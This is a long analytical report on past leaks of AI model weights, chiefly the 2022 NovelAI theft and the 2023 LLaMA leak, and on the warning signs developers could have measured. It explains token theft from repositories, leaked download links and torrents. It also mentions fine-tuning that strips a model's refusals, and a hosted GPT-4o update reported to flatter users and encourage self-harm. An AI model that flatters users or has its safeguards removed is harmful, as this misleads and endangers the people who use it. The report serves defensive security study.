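# Past leaks of AI model weights and the warning signs they offered

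## What model weights are and what counts as a leak

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the files that hold them can run and alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge, so many companies keep the files private. Between 2022 and 2024, the weights of several models still became public, or did so sooner than the developer had planned. These models included an image generator from the start-up NovelAI, Meta's language model LLaMA, and a language model from the French company Mistral that circulated under the name Miqu. Intruders stole some of these files, and people who had legitimately received copies leaked others. Developers would like to know whether anything they could have measured changed before the files got out.

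### What the files contain

A language model processes text in fragments called tokens. It converts each token into a list of numbers, then puts the numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the multipliers in those layers. They start out close to random, and the training program adjusts them a little at a time, over a vast number of examples, until the predictions improve. Image generators have a different layout but contain the same kind of weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says in its report on openly available weights that a model's performance also depends on other things, including its architecture (the arrangement of the layers) and how the developer trained it.

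On a disk, the weights are long arrays of numbers with a label for each layer. A few small files stored with them usually describe the architecture and the vocabulary of tokens. To run the model, a user loads the arrays into memory and starts a program that does the multiplications in the right order. Such programs are free to download for common architectures, and an engineer who has only the arrays can often work out the architecture from their labels and shapes. Running the model doesn't require the training data or the computers that did the training.

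Copying a model's weights costs far less than developing the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. A thief pays only for a download and some hardware. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US research organisation, called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they let an attacker directly use the results of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing.

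A model's file size is the number of weights times the number of bits used to store each one. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each takes up 140 gigabytes. Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs about 35 gigabytes, and the rounding changes its behaviour slightly. A quantised copy is quicker to move and runs on cheaper machines. A developer that watches only for very large transfers out of its network could also miss the copy leaving, and because the copy no longer matches the original byte for byte, a simple file comparison will not show where it came from.

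### Why a developer cannot take a copy back

Most commercial models stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests through a website or an API (an interface for other software) and get answers back. This gives the developer a good deal of control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls: monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, spotting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and, if necessary, withdrawing the model. The developer has none of these controls over a copy on someone else's machine. The holder can retrain the copy for another purpose, remove its safety measures or pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

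Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that outside testers found an April update of the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI published the weights of the other model, gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. It can't withdraw that model as it did the GPT-4o update, because it has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing their copies.

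Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can undo much of that training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". The term describes a model whose refusals someone has removed. These were modified versions of models that anyone may download, but the technique works just as well on a leaked model.

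Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where programmers keep and share code, can still take files down. Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier for casual misusers, though not for determined ones. NTIA points out that people tend to run large models in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive legal demands, while a small model on a home computer is out of reach of such demands.

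Takedowns work worst against torrents, a way of sharing files in which downloaders pass pieces to one another, so there is no single server to switch off. The file stays available as long as enough people who have the pieces remain connected. Mistral used a torrent to release its model Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, so weights that appear in a torrent are not necessarily leaked.

### What counts as a leak

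In this report, a leak means that model weights become available to people the developer had not authorised, whether through theft, a breach of terms or a mistake. If the developer publishes the weights deliberately, that is a release, and the model is called open-weight. In both cases the public gets the same files and they cannot be taken back, but a developer that plans a release has the chance to test the model for public use first.

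A gated release falls between a private model and an open one. The developer gives copies of the weights only to applicants it approves, typically researchers. Each approved applicant becomes an outside holder, meaning a person or organisation other than the developer that has a copy. A commercial customer that runs a model on its own machines is also an outside holder. The barrier to further sharing is then mostly a licence, and NTIA observes that the restrictions in AI licences can be hard to enforce. The weights can therefore leak without any hacking if one holder shares the files, and they can also leak if one holder's security fails.

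A copy that gets out a few days before a planned open release also counts as a leak. The developer loses only those days, but it may have wanted them for final tests or corrections, and the early version is the one that spreads.

Headlines about stolen AI often concern something other than leaked weights. For example, OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers two events but doesn't report that weights left the company in either. In one, Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to extract the capabilities of its model Claude. The usual method is distillation, which means training another model to imitate a large number of the original model's answers. The new model may become quite good, and the developer may have lost something valuable, but the original weights stay where they were and the developer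 can close the accounts. The same is true when a user persuades a hosted model to ignore its safeguards or logs in with someone else's password.

The other event is a leak of source code, the instructions that programmers write. Through a packaging error, Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of the code for Claude Code, its programming tool. This kind of code runs outside a model and sends requests to it. It does not contain the learned numbers, so a person who has it still cannot run Claude.

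A company can also lose know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with losing weights, which are discrete files that a company can gather in one place and lock up, while the techniques behind a model are spread over code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and can escape in a conversation. A computer can log the copying of a file, which helps somewhat in looking for warning signs. The categories do overlap, though. The paper also notes that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, and in the NovelAI case weights and code circulated together. Anlatan, which owns NovelAI, complained in a takedown notice to GitHub about a user who distributed "our model and development code".

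Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft as of December 2025, a statement that policymakers may well repeat. Taken literally, it appears to conflict with the NovelAI case, in which the model's owner had said in writing that the model was circulating without permission. The most likely explanation is that the statement covers only closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, since it appears in a passage about them, whereas NovelAI was a small company with an image generator. The statement may also depend on what counts as theft, since LLaMA and Miqu were leaked by people who had received their copies legitimately. A developer would be wrong to read "no thefts" as "no leaks", because most of the known leaks did not involve a break-in at the developer.

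| Model | Date of leak | Route | Who held the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | August 2022 | Early copies, shortly before the public release | Researchers with early access |
| NovelAI's image model (Anlatan) | October 2022 | Theft from code repositories | The developer |
| LLaMA (Meta) | March 2023 | Gated release | Approved researchers |
| SDXL 0.9 (Stability AI) | July 2023 | Early copies, shortly before the public release | Researchers with early access |
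| Miqu (Mistral) | January 2024 | Early access for a customer | A customer |

The last column gives the class of holder and does not identify a culprit.

### Key risk indicators

Banks and retailers have long tried to anticipate losses, and their terms also apply to leaks of model weights. A key risk indicator is a quantity that an organisation measures because it should change before a loss occurs. Each indicator has a threshold, the level at which somebody has to act. Beasley, Branson and Hancock (2010), in *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management*, stress that managers should set both the threshold and the response in advance.

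Their most everyday example is a chain of family buffet restaurants. When petrol prices rise, families have less to spend and eat out less often. The chain therefore tracks petrol prices and oil futures, and promotes cheaper offers when they rise. The petrol price is a leading indicator because it changes before the chain loses money, whereas the number of empty tables is a lagging indicator, which is accurate but shows the loss only after it has happened.

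A lagging indicator is much less useful for weights than for the restaurant, which can use what it learns from one bad month in the next. Forum posts, torrent download counts, or a recipient mark (a hidden difference in one recipient's copy that lets the developer trace a leak to its source) can confirm that the weights are out but can't bring the files back, so preventing a leak requires a leading indicator.

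To find leading indicators, Beasley and colleagues recommend starting from a past loss and working backwards through the intermediate events to the root cause. The nearer an indicator is to the root cause, the more time it leaves for a response. In a gated release, the loss might be a public torrent, the intermediate event one recipient's files turning up on a second machine, and the root cause a decision to send copies to a great many people. But the early conditions are also present in releases where nothing goes wrong. Every gated release creates outside holders, so their existence alone is not a useful warning sign.

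Suppose 100 developers hold gated releases and 5 of them suffer a leak. An indicator crosses its threshold in all 5 cases, but also in 40 of the 95 without a leak, so only 5 of its 45 alarms, or 11%, are followed by a leak. Someone who studied only the 5 leaks would think the indicator perfect. The record of real leaks has the same defect because uneventful releases don't make news, so leaks need to be compared with breaches in which the weights did not leak.

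Working backwards is also vulnerable to hindsight bias, because almost any detail can look like a warning once the outcome is known. A candidate indicator therefore has to meet three conditions for each leak in the table: the quantity was observable before the weights left, the developer could have recorded it then, and the threshold would have seemed reasonable to someone who did not know the outcome.

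Timing rules out many possible warning signs. Message-board discussion of a leaked model is easy to find, but it doesn't count as a warning if it began on the day the files appeared.

Whether the developer could have recorded the quantity is a stricter test than whether anyone could have observed it. If a customer's employee copies the weights to a private drive, the customer's logs may record it that evening, but the developer won't know unless its contract gives it access to those logs. A person's intention to share a file is harder still to record, since it may exist for weeks without leaving a trace that any company could collect.

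Hindsight is most misleading when setting a threshold. Suppose a developer sends its weights to 1,000 researchers, one of whom posts them online. The developer would have exceeded a limit of 900 recipients, but nobody could have said beforehand why the limit should be 900 rather than 90 or 5,000. A limit is defensible if it follows from something the developer knew at the time, such as how many applicants its staff could check or how many recipients' downloads it could monitor. Even then, the limit is only an indicator, and Beasley and colleagues warn that an indicator does not itself manage a risk and that a badly designed one can create a false sense of security.

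## NovelAI, 2022: model files taken from code repositories

NovelAI started in June 2021 as a subscription service that helped people write stories. On 3 October 2022 its owner, Anlatan, added an image generator that drew in the style of Japanese animation. Three days later the company announced that someone had broken into its GitHub repository, the online folder that held its code. The image model soon circulated freely, and people with a suitable graphics card could run it at home without a subscription. Of the five leaks listed earlier, this is the only one in which intruders took the files from the developer.

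### What the intruders took

Anlatan built its image model by taking Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had released openly that August, and training it further on anime pictures. NovelAI explained its other changes in a technical post that was online by 11 October. It raised the prompt limit from Stable Diffusion's 75 tokens to 225. Its engineers also grouped the training pictures by shape instead of cropping them all to squares, because a model that learns from cropped pictures often draws people without heads or feet. The company had received Stable Diffusion for research before the public launch, so it was holding another developer's unreleased weights shortly before the leak.

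Anlatan announced on Twitter on 6 October that hackers had got into its GitHub repository and that NovelAI's source code had leaked, according to the Japanese news site Gigazine, quoted in Wikipedia's *NovelAI*. Source code alone would not have let anyone run the generator. The best evidence that the weights also leaked is the takedown notice mentioned earlier, which Anlatan sent to GitHub in November and which covers both the model and the code.

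*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) also describes a leak of both the model and its training code, but it says the hackers attacked NovelAI's server and doesn't mention GitHub. The company's own account is more reliable. It also fits the November complaint, in which Anlatan traced some of the copied code to one of its own repositories.

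Public accounts don't establish whether the intruder found the weights in a repository or only a way to download them from somewhere else. Stable Diffusion has roughly a billion weights, so a copy takes up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 32. GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, so developers who want to keep weights there have to use an add-on for large files. Many instead put the weights in rented cloud storage and write the address, and sometimes the password, in the code.

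The point of entry is not public either. The Japanese technology site ASCII.jp wrote on 2 December that nobody had disclosed it, and no later explanation appears to exist. The site considered the leaked code probably genuine. It dated the leak to 8 October, two days after the company's announcement, which may be a mistake or may be the day the files began to circulate widely.

### How the files spread

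People could download the files through what Zhang and colleagues call a "shared seed". They presumably mean a torrent, where a seed is a computer that shares its complete copy of the files with other downloaders. The files also spread quickly on Chinese social media, along with tutorials.

Zhang and colleagues used that sudden arrival as a natural experiment. They argue that China had no image generators of its own before October 2022 and that foreign ones were hard to access. They collected 197,068 orders placed between January 2022 and February 2023 on a large Chinese platform for commissioning art. They compared the market for drawings of anime characters, which the leaked model could produce, with the market for wallpapers, which they assumed it had not affected. The two markets had moved in parallel before the leak, so they attributed the gap that opened afterwards to the leaked model.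 They report that the average price of a character drawing fell by 64%, while the number of orders rose by 121% and total revenue by 56%. Artists who had joined the platform before the leak still won 97% of the orders.

The three figures are inconsistent if read as ordinary percentages, because a 64% fall in prices and a 121% rise in orders would reduce revenue by about 20%. They are consistent if they are differences in logarithms, which are common in this type of analysis. In that case, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. Each figure has the same direction on either reading. A harder problem is that people in China may have started using other image generators in the same months, including openly released versions of Stable Diffusion, and the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the leaked files.

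### How a stolen token opens a private repository

In other breaches in 2022, thieves used stolen access tokens to get into private repositories. An access token is a long string of characters that a program sends to GitHub in place of a password. Programs need tokens because much of the work on a company's code is automated. A build server might fetch the latest version every night, when nobody is there to type a password or confirm the login on a phone.

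The thief first gets a copy of the token, which may be in a settings file on an employee's laptop, in the logs of a build server, or in the database of an outside service that the company uses. GitHub checks whether the token is valid, and a valid token works for a thief much as it does for the program that normally uses it. The thief can then list the repositories that the token can read. If the token's creator gave it broad rights, the list may include every private repository in the company.

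The next step is to clone the repositories, which means downloading complete copies. Programmers do this every day to get a version they can work on. A clone normally includes the project's history as well as its current files, so the thief may also get a password deleted from the code a year ago.

The thief can then search the copies for ways into other systems. The security company Sophos warns in *GitHub code signing certificates stolen but will be revoked this week* that private repositories may contain login details for other systems. Security specialists call moving from one system to another in this way "lateral movement". At an AI company, the next system could be the storage that holds the weights.

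In April 2022 GitHub warned that someone was taking data out of private repositories. TechRadar's *A mystery hacker is smuggling data out of private code repositories* described the case. The thief had stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Heroku and Travis CI, two outside services that used the tokens to act on GitHub on a user's behalf. A company could therefore have its code stolen because one of its programmers had connected an outside tool, even if the company had not mishandled any passwords.

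On 6 December 2022, someone cloned several of GitHub's own repositories with a token from a machine account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. GitHub noticed and revoked the token the next day, as Sophos recounts, but the thief already had the copies. They included certificates that GitHub used to sign its software so that users' computers could recognise it as genuine. GitHub could revoke the certificates, which made them much less useful to the thief, but a developer has no equivalent way to revoke stolen weights.

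Okta (2022), which sells login software, briefly described a similar loss in the same month. GitHub alerted it to suspicious access, and Okta's investigation found that someone had copied its code repositories. The company temporarily restricted access, suspended every connection between GitHub and outside applications, checked recent changes to the code and replaced its GitHub credentials. It didn't disclose how the intruder got in, so a stolen token is only one possibility. Okta also stated that the security of its service does not depend on keeping its source code secret, but a company that sells access to a private model can't say the same about its weights.

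These thefts show that a company can lose private repositories in several ways, but they are not evidence of how NovelAI was breached. Its intruder could equally have used an employee's password, a badly configured server or an insider's access. The number of ways has since grown. In May 2026 GitHub detected a malicious code editor extension on an employee's device, through which an attacker may have taken about 3,800 internal repositories, according to PC Watch's *GitHubが不正アクセス被害。内部リポジトリ約3,800件流出の可能性* (2026).

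### The attempt to take the files back

By November Anlatan was asking websites to remove copies. On 12 November it sent Google two complaints about Colab notebooks, documents that let people run code on Google's computers through a web browser. Anlatan wrote that the notebooks were distributing leaked NovelAI checkpoint files. A checkpoint stores a model's weights at one point in training, so these complaints are further evidence that the weights had leaked. In one complaint, Anlatan mentioned that Google's form would not accept the address of a Colab notebook. A user later copied the complaints into a Hugging Face discussion whose Japanese title begins *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* (roughly, "suspected copyright infringement").

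Anlatan filed its GitHub complaint on 30 November, almost eight weeks after the breach was announced. It asked GitHub to remove one repository and 23 forks, which are copies that other users make under their own accounts. GitHub requires the complainant to identify each fork separately. Anlatan said this was the second time it had found the same user distributing its files. Before disabling anything, GitHub contacted some or all of the owners and gave them a chance to make changes.

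Anlatan objected to the repository's links for downloading the leaked software and its copy of code from NovelAI's servers. Taking the repository down would remove one set of links to the weights and one copy of the code, but it would not affect a torrent or people who had already followed the links.

Sixteen of the 23 forks had "NovelAI" in their names, while the main repository and the other seven forks had "ImageAI". The owner probably renamed the repository after most of the copying. If so, an employee who searched GitHub for the product's name would have found most of the copies but missed the original.

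Anlatan answered "No" when the form asked whether it had technological measures in place to control access to the work. The question relates to the part of copyright law that forbids people to break copy protection, so the answer is not an admission that the company had left its repository open. In the same complaint, Anlatan states that the user had no authorisation to access the repository that held the original code.

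NovelAI later published the weights of its early image models itself. *Image Generation Models*, a page of NovelAI's user guide, lists three of them, including the original anime model in a "Full" and a "Curated" version. The licences restrict commercial use. NovelAI describes the Full version as its oldest anime model and offers it for research and personal use. The page doesn't mention the leak or state whether these are the files that leaked. By the time of that guide, the company was selling a fourth generation of models, which it had trained from scratch without Stable Diffusion. Keeping the first generation secret evidently mattered less to it by then than in October 2022. For a small company whose models soon become outdated, takedowns that only slow the spread of a leaked model may still protect some revenue while it trains the next one.

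### Models that may descend from the leaked one

Besides fine-tuning leaked weights, a person can merge them with another model's weights by averaging the corresponding numbers. They can then publish the merged model without saying where it came from.

People often suspect that Anything V3, an anime image model on Hugging Face, derives from NovelAI's leaked model, but the evidence is weak. In the Hugging Face discussion, one user claims that the model's publisher confessed to copyright infringement, and quotes Anlatan's complaints to Google as support. Those complaints are about notebooks that distributed NovelAI's own files, and the quoted text does not name Anything V3. Other participants dismiss the accusation as spam, and one insists that Anlatan never sent a complaint about the model.

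A comparison of the weights would be more informative. An analyst would have to subtract Stable Diffusion's weights from each model and check whether the remaining differences resemble each other, since both models could have inherited any overall similarity from Stable Diffusion. NovelAI's later release makes this possible without using the leaked files. Without such a comparison, the claim that Anything V3 descends from NovelAI's model remains an allegation.

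### What Anlatan could have measured beforehand

At any time before the launch, Anlatan could have listed every place that held a copy of the image model and every credential that could read it. Some credentials needed that access, because the servers that generate the images have to load the weights. But the company could have required that no credential for reading code also give access to the weights, whether directly or through a password stored in the code. This rule would have seemed reasonable even before the breach, because GitHub's warning in April, six months earlier, had already shown customers that an outsider could obtain a working token through someone else's mistake.

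This kind of list measures exposure but doesn't predict when an attack will come. If Anlatan kept its weights where someone with access to its code could also reach them, the list would have shown as much exposure in a week without an attack as in the week of the theft. It would have been useful mainly because the company could have fixed the problem at once, by moving the files or limiting what the access tokens could reach.

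Unusual copying is closer to the theft itself. Build servers clone repositories all day, so an alarm for every clone would be useless. It is rarer for an account that normally reads one repository to download dozens within a few minutes, or to connect from an unfamiliar network. But at 100 megabits per second, a 2-gigabyte model takes less than three minutes to download. GitHub didn't react to the theft of its own repositories until the next day, and Okta learned from GitHub that its code had been accessed. An alarm that a person reads the next morning is a lagging indicator. To prevent the loss, the system would have to cut off the token automatically during the download, which would sometimes block a programmer who was doing nothing wrong. It is unknown whether Anlatan kept the necessary logs.

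The rise in demand was public. According to Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan's anime community* (2022), so many people tried the generator, mostly from Japan and South Korea, that the company had to pause the service for emergency maintenance. Critics also objected that NovelAI had trained the model on artists' work without consent, and by 5 October Danbooru, the image site that had supplied the training pictures, had publicly distanced itself from the company.

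Demand has serious weaknesses as a warning sign, though. Anlatan had three days' warning at most. Nieman Lab attributes the interruption to both the traffic and a hacking incident, so the attack may have caused some of the disruption. NovelAI had also grown fast before without any known leak. Its cloud provider, CoreWeave, advertised in October 2021 that the service had gone from nothing to 40,000 users in three months. Some of the figures for its popularity come too late to count, such as the 2,111 pictures tagged with its name on the Japanese art site Pixiv by 13 October. A surge in demand makes a model more attractive to steal, but developers hope for one at every launch. Anlatan chose the launch date itself, so it could have checked its storage and its tokens in September, before the surge.

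## LLaMA, 2023: copies sent to approved researchers

Meta was already sending copies of LLaMA to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into the company to obtain it. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced the model in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and invited researchers to apply for the files. About a week later, someone shared the files through a torrent, and anyone could download them without Meta's approval.

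The models were unusually good for their size. Meta claimed that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion, on most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). People could use GPT-3 only as a hosted service. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA could run on a single data-centre graphics processor, which cost a few dollars an hour to rent, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. LLaMA appeared about three months after ChatGPT, when many programmers wanted a language model of their own to experiment with.

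### How Meta gave out copies

Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would grant access case by case to academic researchers, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. The licence prohibited commercial use. Meta argued that few researchers had the resources to train or run a large language model, and that this lack of access was holding back work on known faults such as bias and misinformation.

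Applicants filled in a Google form. Meta explained on LLaMA's GitHub page that it would email download links to those it approved. They then had to paste the link into a short script, which fetched the files.

This was a personal download link, which Meta generated for one approved recipient and described as "signed". With signed links, the storage server uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the web address and any conditions, such as an expiry date, and the signature becomes part of the link. When a request arrives, the server repeats the calculation and sends the file if the result matches. The server can confirm that the link is genuine but not who is using it, so the link works for anyone who has it.

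Meta's script fetched every model size on its list through the same link, so one link was enough to download all four models. Meta could have issued a separate link for each size and sent the largest model only to groups able to use it. Meta's code split the 65-billion-parameter model across eight graphics processors, which few individual applicants would have had. If the leaker had received a link for only the smallest model, that leak would not have included the other three.

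The script also kept the link in plain text after the recipient pasted it in, so a recipient who shared the script along with the weights would also share the link.

### More than 100,000 requests and an unknown number of approvals

When Meta launched LLaMA's successor in July 2023, it wrote that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. This figure counts applications over almost five months, not outside holders of the model. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) repeats the figure as a number of requests. It is unknown how many of the requests arrived in the week before the leak.

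Meta doesn't appear to have published how many people it approved. Two US senators asked for the number and the approval criteria in June 2023, but there seems to be no public answer. Hundreds or tens of thousands of people could have had the weights on the day of the leak.

There is almost as little evidence about how well Meta checked applicants. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cites numerous Reddit comments that Meta gave access without much questioning. Shawn Presser, a researcher who helped spread the leaked files, described the recipients as "hand-picked", but he got his own copy through the leak. Neither source had access to Meta's records.

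Spread over the 144 days between the announcement and the launch of the successor, 100,000 requests come to about 700 a day. If a member of staff needed ten minutes to confirm that an applicant existed and worked where they claimed, checking a day's requests would take about 116 hours, or the full working day of 14 or 15 people, weekends included. Meta could afford that, but it is not publicly known whether it carried out such checks.

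A company in this position could use as an indicator how many applications it approves in a day, compared with how many its staff can check properly. If approvals exceed that capacity, the staff are no longer deciding case by case, even if the company announced that they would. Meta could have recorded both numbers from the first day. But the indicator measures only the quality of the vetting. A real researcher with a university address would pass a ten-minute check and could still share the files.

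### The torrent and the pull request

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the most exact time for the leak. A user called "llamanon" posted a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board, at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday, 2 March. The post appeared in a long-running thread where people tried out chatbots. The Verge and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the leak to Friday, 3 March. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still Thursday morning in Chicago at the time Analytics India Magazine gives. The later date may be when the files became widely known, or one of the accounts may be wrong. On either date, Meta had been taking applications for only about a week.

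Someone then offered the torrent on Meta's GitHub page through a pull request, a proposal to change the files in a repository. Visitors can read a pull request before the owner decides whether to accept it. According to Analytics India Magazine, this one was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and put the torrent link beside Meta's application form. A second pull request offered another set of weights. *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, a guide to using the model at home, told readers they could either fill in Meta's form or use the torrent in the "cheeky" pull request.

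Meta refused to tell The Verge whether the files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, told the site that he had compared them with the official files and found that they matched.

Analytics India Magazine also reports that the leaker left a unique identifier in the model, which Meta had put there to catch leakers. That would be a recipient mark, but the magazine was probably describing the personal download link, which was in the script beside the weights. If Di Ferrante compared the torrent with a copy Meta had sent to someone else, a match would mean the weights themselves carried no mark.

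### The link that still worked

Presser, whose user name is shawwn, later published the full text of an interview he gave The Verge on 6 March. After hearing about LLaMA, he started to download the torrent, which would have taken more than 16 hours. He didn't want to wait, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a complete download link, which he used to download the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. He was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour.

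Presser then published a GitHub page, *llama-dl* (2023), with a version of the script that used the leaked link, and announced it on Twitter. He acknowledged on the page that knowingly using a private link might be illegal, but he doubted that Meta would go after people for trying something it advertised as open source. The link stopped working within two hours, and he noted the closure at 2:43 a.m. US Central time on 5 March.

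Closing the link delayed people only briefly. The torrent was still available, and Presser, who already had the files, had a new download ready 75 minutes after he noted the closure, according to his log of changes. Storage companies usually charge for every gigabyte that leaves their servers. At 5 cents per gigabyte, for example, a thousand downloads of the LLaMA files would cost almost $12,000. Presser avoided this charge by copying the files to a Cloudflare storage service that didn't have one. He assumed that thousands of people used the new download.

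If Analytics India Magazine has the right time for the 4chan post, the leaker's link kept working for about 64 hours after the files became public. If the later date is correct, it worked for between 27 and 51 hours. Presser wrote that he was shocked nobody else seemed to have noticed the link. Others may have used it without saying so, and only Meta's logs could show whether they did.

This account is part observation and part inference. Presser saw the link, used it and watched it fail. He also checked the files from Meta's server against the leaked ones. A torrent includes a digital fingerprint for each piece of its contents, and his torrent program accepted the server's files as identical. That fits with Di Ferrante's comparison and is good evidence that the leaked models were genuine.

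Presser inferred that the link belonged to the leaker, who had included it by accident. This is likely, since each applicant Meta approved received a link and pasted it into the same script. But the leaker could have got the folder, including the script, from a colleague who had received the link, in which case it would lead Meta to the colleague. Presser also thought that the leaker was not a Meta employee because there was an application process, but he had no direct evidence about the person.

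His account of how Meta could find the leaker is also a guess, as he made clear in the interview. He supposed that an employee approved each applicant and generated a link in an internal dashboard, so Meta would have a list of links to compare with the one in the torrent. Meta probably kept such a list, but it is not known whether it made the comparison or what it did with the result. Analytics India Magazine inferred that Meta had done nothing because the torrent was still up after a few days, but Meta had no way to shut down a torrent.

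Meta also did not explain why the link stopped working. Presser believed the company had noticed what he and his readers were doing. The timing supports him, but outsiders could not have told whether the link had instead reached a preset expiry date.

### Why a download limit would have fired too late

The leaked set contained 235,164,838,073 bytes, or about 235 gigabytes, according to the final version of Presser's page. The four models Meta announced have about 118 billion weights in total, which would fill 236 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the link delivered all four models without quantisation. Presser's notes give a speed for each download method, which can be used to calculate how long the full set took to download.

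| Source of the files | Speed (megabytes per second) | Time for the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's server, highest speed | 220 | About 18 minutes |
| Meta's server, timed download | About 200 | 19 minutes 21 seconds |
| Presser's copy at Cloudflare | 40 | 98 minutes |
| Torrent on 4 March | 11 | About 6 hours |

Meta could have limited each link to two full downloads, or about 470 gigabytes in total. An honest recipient needs only one, and the second allows for a broken connection or a move to another machine. This limit would have been reasonable even without knowledge of the leak, and Meta could have enforced it because a storage server can count the bytes it sends for each link.

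The first full download would have been the leaker's own, and it would have looked like any other approved researcher's. The leaker then made a torrent, which passed the files between other people's computers, so Meta's count for the link would have stayed at one however many copies people made. The second download would have been Presser's, about two and a half days after the 4chan post by the earlier dating, and it would have used up the allowance without exceeding it. The alarm would have sounded within seconds of the start of a third download, when the first of his readers tried the link.

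The limit would therefore have closed the link up to two hours sooner than it actually closed, when the torrent was already days old. A stricter limit wouldn't have helped either, because no limit on repeat downloads can catch a leak that needs only one. If each link had allowed a single download, the alarm would have gone off when Presser found the script, but also for every researcher whose connection failed halfway.

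A download limit does work against a person who passes on the link instead of the files, which is easier than sending 235 gigabytes. The link would have stopped working after the first person or two, whereas without a limit, a single forwarded message could have supplied a whole department or a public forum at Meta's expense.

However, each model needs a separate count. The 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so an allowance of 470 gigabytes would cover more than 30 copies of it.

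Meta later introduced limits of this kind. It told users that download links for Llama 2, released in July 2023, would expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. Links for the 2024 model Llama 3.1 stayed valid for 48 hours and allowed up to five downloads of each model, according to *Download Llama*, a saved copy of the instructions. The largest Llama 3.1 model leaked anyway, shortly before its release. A 24-hour expiry would almost certainly have disabled the LLaMA leaker's link before Presser found it. He and his readers would have had to wait about six hours for the torrent instead of 20 minutes.

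### What Meta could have known before the leak

Before 2 March, the best information Meta had about the risk of a leak came from its own decisions. It knew exactly how many people it had approved and that each could download every model size. Even if each recipient was very unlikely to share the files, each approval raised the chance that somebody would. Meta could also see how many recipients had downloaded the 65-billion-parameter model, which would have given it the number of complete sets outside the company.

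Meta had very little time to act on these numbers, because the torrent appeared only six or seven days after the release. A team that reviewed the figures every Friday would have met at most once before the leak, and a monthly report would have come out weeks after it. A gated release needs limits on the number of approvals from the first morning, because the files may leak as soon as the first batch of approval emails goes out.

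Meta's experience with earlier models may have been reassuring. In its statement after the leak, Meta said it had shared those large language models with researchers in the same way. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called LLaMA the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public. If that is right, none of the earlier models had leaked publicly, and treating outside copies alone as a warning sign would have produced a false alarm each time.

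Early copies of Stable Diffusion had leaked in August 2022, when researchers had access ahead of the public release. Two months later, a model was stolen from NovelAI, and people quickly began using it. LLaMA was also more attractive than many earlier research models because its smaller versions could run on modest hardware. These were reasons to expect that a recipient would try to leak LLaMA, but they did not show which one would try, or when.

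### Meta defends the release and asks for takedowns

On Monday 6 March, Meta said it would keep releasing its AI tools to approved researchers, Nellis reported for Reuters in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. The company conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but maintained that its release strategy balanced responsibility with openness. It gave Vice a longer version of the statement, which neither confirmed nor denied the leak.

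"Circumvent" fits the people who downloaded the torrent. It fits the leaker less well if Presser is right, because that person had applied and been approved. The approval process would then have worked as designed, and the breach would have come later, when the recipient broke the licence. Better vetting might have turned this person away, but the statement didn't address how Meta vetted applicants.

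Meanwhile Meta was asking websites to remove copies. Within days of the leak, Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, shared a notice from GitHub about a repository that Meta wanted removed and warned people not to upload the LLaMA weights. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a complaint about Presser's page, which had been up for 15 days.

Meta named only Presser's repository in its notice and stated that all or most of the copies infringed its rights to the same extent. Under its procedure for networks of more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Anlatan had needed to list each copy separately in its NovelAI complaint.

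As in NovelAI's case, the takedown removed a way to find the files, but the files remained in the torrent and in Presser's storage at Cloudflare. His announcement already had more than 140,000 views by the time of his interview. Meta based its complaint on copyright, and it is not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

### The senators' letter

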